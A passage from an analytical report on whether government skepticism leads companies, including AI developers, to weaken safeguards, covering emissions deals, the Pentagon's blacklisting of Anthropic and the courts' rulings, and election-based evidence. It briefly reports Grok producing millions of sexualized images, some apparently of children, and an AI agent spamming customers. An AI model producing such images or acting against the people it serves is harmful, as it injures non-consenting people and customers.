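| Plan | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|
| Existing Obama-era rule | About 5% |
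| Deal with California | 3.7% |
| Trump's final rule | 1.5% |

The companies applied the deal to all the cars they sold in the United States because they wanted a single national standard. California and the states that copied its rules made up more than a third of the market. Car companies also plan their models years ahead, so a company that relaxed its designs for Trump's rule might have had to redo them for his successor.

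The Justice Department responded by investigating whether the four companies had broken competition law by acting together, but dropped the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case. The federal government also revoked California's authority to set its own standards, and GM, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the Trump administration in the litigation that followed. The four companies still signed binding contracts with California in August 2020, as did Volvo.

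The deal mattered for only a short time. GM changed sides weeks after Joe Biden won the 2020 election, and in December 2021 his administration adopted stricter rules for the 2023 to 2026 models. The companies in the deal were willing to keep a standard that would be slow to rebuild, which fits the prediction about firms that expect a new government. But the deal was weaker than the rule it replaced, and most of the industry did not join.

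A later deal with truck makers held up less well. In 2023 they promised to follow California's zero-emission truck rules even if someone else overturned the state's authority. After Congress and Trump revoked that authority in 2025, four of them sued to get out of the promise, and the Justice Department joined their side.

### Insurers, business customers and advertisers

Insurers can encourage safeguards by charging careful companies less or refusing to cover careless ones. They campaigned for airbags partly because they paid for injuries. But in late 2025, several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, sought approval to exclude AI from some business policies instead of pricing the risk, and the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. That is half the $600 million in the suicide example. A company that can't buy insurance has more reason to be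 careful, but no insurer inspects it.

Business customers want software that keeps secrets and follows instructions. But few spend much to get it, according to Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official quoted in CyberScoop's *Critics warn America’s ‘move fast’ AI strategy could cost it the global market*. At one company she advised, an AI agent flooded customers with notifications. The company left the agent running because it depended on the agent for something else. If firms tolerate a fault that annoys their own customers, they will probably do less about harm to people they never deal with.

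Customer pressure can be weak when a product harms people who are not its customers, as Grok's sexualized images did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million such images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The users who requested the images got what they wanted. During those 11 days, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors. It restricted the feature after governments opened investigations and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.

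Advertisers worry about their brands' public image, but they can be hard to organize. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest hate speech. Facebook made some concessions, but its revenue that quarter was still 22% higher than a year earlier because it had millions of smaller advertisers. X later lost advertisers too, but did not restore its old rules. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, so advertisers may gain some influence there too.

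### Employees

Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and a company that ignores them may lose them to a rival. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

In February 2025 Google dropped that promise. By then its rivals were selling AI to the military, and Google had cut thousands of jobs, which makes threats to quit less effective. Employees in 2018 had won a decision about one contract and a policy that lasted less than seven years.

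Employees can put strong pressure on a company, but not always toward caution, because they also own shares and want it to succeed. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had fired as chief executive. They were about to sell shares at a price that would have made many of them rich.

### Washington against the states

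Companies have asked the federal government to remove some of these pressures. According to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, OpenAI proposed in March 2025 that developers who voluntarily worked with the government should get "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations" on the security of frontier models. OpenAI did not want mandatory tests in return. Google also asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic argued that developers should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical risks to national security.

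Congress has so far refused to ban state AI regulation. In 2025 Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it after Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) recounts that she wanted federal protection for children first. A second attempt, through that year's defense bill, also failed.

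Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on December 11, 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some of their funding from a $42 billion federal broadband program. The order singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by AI and suggested that it might force models to give false answers, a concern similar to the Action Plan's skepticism about bias.

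The president cannot cancel a state law by order without a court or Congress. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and SB 53 took effect on schedule. But the order can still weaken state laws, because a company that expects them to be overturned may delay hiring people to comply, and a state that needs the broadband money may hesitate to pass new ones.

More recent bills would replace state rules with federal ones. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state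 laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The stalled Senate draft would have combined preemption of state laws with the power to block unsafe models, though companies could have challenged a block in court. Stan reports that negotiators were still fighting over who would run the safety tests. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills. Federal preemption would not necessarily weaken safeguards, because a strict federal rule could replace several weak state ones. But if Congress banned state laws without replacing them, only courts, customers and foreign governments would be left to press companies for safeguards.

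### The Pentagon and Anthropic

National officials can also punish a company for keeping a safeguard. Until early 2026, Anthropic was a favored military supplier, with a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms let the Pentagon use Anthropic's model Claude for analyzing foreign intelligence and conducting cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

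Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets without people, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on February 24 but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use a wartime production law to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

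Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The formal designation of Anthropic followed in March.

Hegseth objected to a company deciding which lawful military uses of its technology to allow, but he did not deny that surveillance or unreliable weapons could do harm. In a memo, his undersecretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Joel Thayer (2026) defends the department on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, saying a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates "operational uncertainty".

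Anthropic answered that it can't see the military's prompts or change or shut down a model once the military has it. The limits existed only in the contract. It sued under two laws, because Hegseth had used both, and the courts disagreed:

| | District court in San Francisco, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law aimed at an "adversary" who may sabotage a system | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person" who may manipulate a product |
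| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes, it punished Anthropic for public criticism | No, it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Any error did no harm, because Anthropic had a chance to respond later |
| Result | Struck down that designation and blocked the wider bans | Upheld the other designation by 2 votes to 1 |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, thought the government's conduct showed it didn't really fear sabotage. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed the company about a contract, "I think we are very close here." Agencies later sought Anthropic's help with Claude Mythos. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

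In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that motives didn't matter under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he answered the company's technical argument by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the military can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". He was also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

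Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading makes it riskier for suppliers to offer safeguards. Anthropic could have expected to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, but it says the designation has cost it billions in business.

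On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google, several technology trade groups and 149 former judges had already filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

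## How much of the change can be put down to what officials said?

Meta announced the end of American fact-checking two weeks before Donald Trump took office, and OpenAI stopped requiring persuasion tests two months after Vice President Vance belittled misinformation in Paris. The dates fit the idea that officials influenced both companies, but they don't prove it. Companies also drop safeguards for other reasons, and each reason should leave different traces:

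| Explanation | When cuts should come | What companies should cut | Which companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official doubt | After officials speak or a rule becomes less likely | Safeguards against the doubted harm | Those under that government |
| Competition | When rivals cut costs or launch sooner | Whatever is slow or expensive, for any harm | All close rivals |
| Falling budgets | After sales or investment fall | Work on every harm | Those short of money |
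| New evidence | After studies find less danger | Safeguards against the harm that now looks smaller | Those in every country |
| Executives' own views | After a new owner arrives or a leader changes their mind | Whatever that person dislikes | One company, not its rivals |
| Lobbying for the doubt | Resistance starts before officials speak | Safeguards the company asked officials to question | Mainly those that lobbied |

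Executives' views do seem to matter. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,917 public positions that 836 large companies took on subjects such as climate change, race and abortion. When a company's leadership came to include more Democrats, the company took more liberal positions.

Their data also show that the average company took about two positions in 2021 but only 0.7 in 2024, so most of the decline came before Trump's second term. Anyone who compared only 2021 with 2025 would wrongly attribute that earlier decline to the new government.

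### When companies ask for the doubt

Lobbying is the hardest explanation to rule out, because it means the company influenced the official. Suppose a company wants to drop a safeguard, persuades a minister that the danger is exaggerated, and drops the safeguard a month later. To an outsider, the minister would seem to have changed the company's mind.

The aspirin maker Schering-Plough threatened pediatricians with a lawsuit ten months before the health secretary withdrew the warning label, so official doubt can't explain why the company opposed a warning. But it can help explain how aspirin makers avoided one until 1985. They probably wouldn't have lobbied officials so hard if they had thought the officials' position made no difference.

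Researchers can partly separate the effect of officials' doubt on companies from the effect of companies' lobbying on officials by studying companies that did not lobby. For those companies, an official's doubt is closer to an outside event. Mercedes-Benz was already preparing to sell airbags in America when the government proposed a delay in 1981, so it probably hadn't asked for one. Lobbying records are a better guide to whether a company lobbied than press releases, because Conway and colleagues found that companies' public positions were only weakly related to their lobbying and campaign contributions.

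Even lobbying records would not show opinions that officials and executives shared from the start. David Sacks, for example, invested in technology companies before he advised the White House on AI. People in the same circles can reach the same view without persuading each other.

### Two elections that pushed in opposite directions

Researchers can't randomly assign governments to companies, but a surprising election result is a partial substitute for random assignment. It changes what people expect from officials overnight, before budgets or scientific evidence have had time to change.

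*Investor Rewards to Climate Responsibility* (Ramelli, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) studied share prices after the US elections of 2016 and 2020. On election day in 2016, betting markets gave Hillary Clinton an 83% chance of winning. Donald Trump won, and a month later he nominated Scott Pruitt, a climate skeptic, to run the EPA. In 2020 Joe Biden won after promising much stricter climate policy.

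The 2016 analysis covered 2,102 companies. About 11% had a good rating for preparing for climate rules, for example by setting targets to cut emissions. The analysis measured how much each company's share price rose or fell beyond what its usual relationship with the market would predict. It then compared well-rated companies with the others, adjusting for industry, size, debt, profits, taxes and foreign sales. Taxes and foreign sales were included because investors expected Trump to change tax and trade policy too.

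| Period | Extra return for climate-responsible companies, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| First trading day after the 2016 election | +0.44 |
| First three days | +1.39 |
| First ten days | +0.72 (not statistically significant) |
| Ten days from Pruitt's nomination | +1.07 |
| Three days in November 2020 with no declared winner | −1.61 |
| First trading day after networks declared Biden the winner | +2.18 |
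| Ten days from then | +3.12 |

Shares in heavy emitters gained after the 2016 election, as one would expect, but so did shares in climate-responsible companies. Ramelli and colleagues suggest that investors expected a "boomerang", in which a rollback provokes voters into demanding stricter rules later. Two findings support this explanation. Among the climate-responsible companies, those with more long-term shareholders gained more. Analysts also hadn't raised their earnings forecasts for these companies for the next few years, so investors were probably looking further ahead.

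If investors did think this way, a company had reason to keep a safeguard that would be slow to rebuild. But the boomerang theory is hard to refute, because responsible companies gained both when a skeptic won and when his opponent did. News about COVID vaccines also moved prices in November 2020. Share prices reflect investors' expectations and don't show what companies did.

The pattern did not return in 2024. In a master's thesis, Strelenko (2025) found that environmentally responsible companies gained 1.14 points after the 2016 election but lost between 1.65 and 2.52 after the 2024 election. In *Political elections and market reactions*, Cosma, Cosma and colleagues (2025) studied 498 of the largest US companies and also found that those with better environmental scores did worse. Koch and Schiereck (2025), in *The Stock Market's Anticipation of the Trump 2024 Election*, found losses at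 companies that earned more of their revenue from green products. Investors may have stopped expecting a backlash, or thought it too distant to matter.

The answer for 2024 also depends on what counts as green. In *2024 US election*, Comincioli and Donadelli (2026) compared 2,430 companies using several measures. Companies with the worst environmental and social ratings beat those with the best by more than 5 points within ten days, but companies with lower carbon emissions relative to revenue or staff did better than those with higher emissions. A study of AI companies that relied only on expert safety grades could run into the same problem.

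### A pause in enforcement

On March 26, 2020, the EPA announced that it did not expect to penalize companies for missing routine monitoring and reporting if COVID-19 was the cause. This was a test of weaker enforcement rather than official doubt, because the agency did not call pollution harmless.

*Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (Persico and Johnson, 2020) compared counties with at least six sites on the EPA's register of toxic polluters with counties that had fewer. Lockdowns were changing traffic and industry everywhere in those weeks, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been unreliable. Comparing the change in one group with the change in the other removes whatever affected both equally. The study also adjusted for stay-at-home orders and for how far people traveled, based on phone location data.

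After the announcement, fine-particle pollution in the more industrial counties rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic meter relative to the others. The published version, *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, puts the increase at 11.8% and links it to 53% more COVID cases and 10.6% more deaths. A chart by the news site Grist shows that pollution did not rise after the same date in the three previous years, so the increase probably wasn't seasonal.

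The method assumes that pollution in both groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. That may be wrong if traffic, which causes a bigger share of pollution elsewhere, collapsed while factories kept running. Adjusting for travel helps but may not fully solve this. The health estimates are less secure than the pollution estimate. Another version of the study gave 39% more cases and 19% more deaths, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*.

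If the pollution result is right, some companies responded within weeks, even though the pollution limits themselves had not changed. That fits the idea that companies cut recurring expenses first, and that inspection and reporting do much to keep a safeguard working.

Investors also seem to value weaker enforcement. In February 2025 Trump paused enforcement of the US law against bribing foreign officials. That day, companies that the government had previously targeted under the law gained an average of $160 million more in market value than expected, according to *Investors saw less risk in 'corrupt' companies* (Rubenfeld, 2025). Companies still under investigation gained the most relative to expectations, which a general rise in the market would not explain.

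### What companies changed after the 2024 election

The closest model for a study of AI companies is *Sentiment and Sustainability* (Artiga Gonzalez, Calluzzo and Gopal, 2025), which counted words about diversity and the environment in the annual reports that the same large US companies filed in 2024 and 2025. Words about diversity fell from 76.6 to 57.9 per report, or 24.4%, while words about the environment fell from 37.6 to 36, a change that was not statistically significant. A bad year for business would probably have affected both subjects, so falling budgets are a poor explanation for the difference.

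But the new government was hostile to both diversity and the environment as subjects, so its hostility alone can't explain the difference either. Artiga Gonzalez and colleagues think foreign rules and international investors may have kept the environmental language in place. Their word list is also rather crude, since one of the words whose use fell most was "exclude", which often has nothing to do with diversity.

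Word counts miss changes in meaning. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DEI and ESG Have Shifted from Opportunities to Risks in Corporate Disclosures* (2025) describes a study of 702 companies, hundreds of which had begun to present diversity and climate work as a financial risk. A company can do that and still use the words as often as before. The results also depend on which documents are counted. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *ESG Shifting Tides* reports that mentions of "sustainability" fell for the first time in 2025 in the statements that large companies send shareholders before annual meetings.

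Companies' public statements don't necessarily match their practice. Meta's 2025 report omitted figures on the makeup of its workforce, but the company still collected them. The 1792 Exchange, a group that campaigns against corporate diversity programs, reviewed the 100 largest federal contractors and wrote in The Washington Times (2026) that their cutbacks were "more limited than they appear".

Data on conduct are scarcer and can be just as hard to interpret. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders, scaled back under new leadership. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), a campaign group, reports that the share of complaints from military servicemembers that ended in some relief fell from 35.4% to 7.4% between one November and the next. Companies may have stopped taking complaints seriously, but the bureau's own report, CFPB (2026), says that credit-repair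 firms and others misused the complaint system, which received more than 6.6 million complaints in 2025. If baseless complaints had raised the total almost fivefold, the rate would have fallen this much even if companies had treated genuine complaints as before.

### The cases compared

| Case | Form of skepticism | Company response | Strongest rival explanation | How well the evidence shows cause |
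|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags, 1981 | Rule withdrawn because officials doubted the remedy | Mercedes-Benz postponed airbags, GM had already cancelled them | Cost and a sales slump | Fairly well for Mercedes-Benz, poorly for GM |
| Aspirin and Reye's syndrome, 1982 | Planned label withdrawn | No warning until 1985 | The makers' own lobbying | Moderately for the delay, poorly for the makers' opposition |
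| OxyContin abuse, 1995 | Reassuring sentence on the label | Purdue played down the danger | Sales | Poorly, since Purdue's claims went beyond the label |
| Hormone therapy, 2025 | Boxed warnings withdrawn | Makers revised their labels | Commercial interest in milder labels | Well, but makers had little choice |
| Online privacy, 2001 | Call for a law dropped, though officials accepted the harm | Advertising networks neglected their own rules | The dot-com crash | Moderately for the neglect, poorly for falling membership |
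| Misinformation on Twitter, 2022 | None from the government in power | Fewer moderators and weaker rules | The new owner's views | Not at all |
| Misinformation on Meta's platforms, 2025 | Threats and investigations | Fact-checking ended in the US but not abroad | Mark Zuckerberg's own views | Fairly well |
| Persuasion by AI, 2025 | Speeches | OpenAI dropped a required test | Fear of having to hold back its models | Poorly |
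| Discrimination by AI, 2025 | Attacks on diversity work in federal guidance and purchasing | OpenAI and Anthropic kept their tests, and several companies published political ones | The old tests were cheap, and some political work had begun earlier | Poorly for cuts, moderately for the new publications |
| Job loss from AI, 2025 | Speeches | More research and training | Good publicity and new customers | No sign that doubt reduced spending |
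| Loss of control of AI, 2025–26 | Speeches, though officials also proposed research | Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but it and OpenAI later delayed training | Competition | Moderately for the promise, not at all for a general retreat |

The best evidence that officials influenced companies comes from Meta and Mercedes-Benz. Meta ended fact-checking only in the country whose officials attacked it, and Mercedes-Benz told regulators at the time that the delay they had proposed had made it reconsider. In both cases officials had made a rule less likely or a safeguard riskier to keep, which goes beyond expressing an opinion.

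None of the cases shows convincingly that officials' statements alone led a company to drop a safeguard. OpenAI's persuasion test is the best candidate, but Google added a similar test under the same government. The statements could still have had a larger effect than it appears, because outsiders would find little evidence if a company dropped a small safeguard without announcing it.

When officials did have an effect, it was sometimes only a delay. Mercedes-Benz announced its American airbags less than two years after postponing them, though the delay still mattered to anyone who crashed in the meantime.

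### A study that could be done for AI

A better test would follow discrimination and cyberattack inside the same AI companies. US officials began to doubt the first harm in January 2025 and accepted the second throughout. If doubt matters, work on discrimination should have fallen behind work on cyberattack after that date, and by more than it was already falling behind. Suppose a company had these numbers of staff on each:

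| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Cyberattack | 40 | 60 | 80 |

The gap grew by 30 in 2025. But it had already grown by 20 in 2024 because models were getting better at hacking, and officials accepted both harms that year. If the gap would have grown by another 20 in 2025 regardless of what officials said, their doubt explains at most 10 of the 30.

A second test comes from April 2026, when Claude Mythos made officials more worried about hacking but did not visibly change their view of discrimination. If companies follow officials, work on cyberattacks should have risen sharply, with no similar rise in work on discrimination. But the model also gave companies direct evidence of the danger, so a rise in work on cyberattacks could be a response to either. Anthropic had already restricted access to the model when the treasury secretary summoned the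 bankers, so that safeguard can't have been a response to the meeting. Only dated records of each decision could show which later safeguards were.

Companies that sell more to the federal government should also have reacted more strongly to the July 2025 purchasing order. If companies with no federal customers changed just as much, the order was probably not the reason.

The study would need these records from at least six companies, starting in mid-2023:

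- staff hours and computing power for each harm, by quarter
- every test the company ran, including those it did not publish
- launches that it delayed or cancelled, and why
- the dates of budget decisions and the memos behind them
- lobbying reports and records of meetings with officials

Auditors could collect much of this information if companies let them look at past years. Companies promised the White House that they would hire such auditors by the end of 2026. Without access to past years, researchers could count the tests for each harm in published system cards. They could also run the same tests on models from before and after each date, where old versions are still available. That would measure how the models behave instead of what companies say about them, although a newer model may do better simply because it is more capable.

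Even with full access, the study would have weaknesses:

- There are few companies. If each of six were equally likely to move either way, all six would move in the predicted direction by chance once in 64 tries. But companies copy one another, so six similar changes count for less than that.
- Companies may have acted before Trump took office, as Meta did. Researchers should leave out the months between the election and the inauguration, or treat them separately.
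- Some work protects against both harms. Training a model to refuse bad requests, for example, doesn't belong to one team's budget.
- Companies can relabel work, as Meta may have done when it began to discuss bias as a political matter.
- The EU duties that began in August 2025 come with a code of practice that covers cyberattack but not ordinary discrimination. A gap that opened after that month could therefore be due to Brussels, which leaves only about seven months in which to see the effect of Washington alone.
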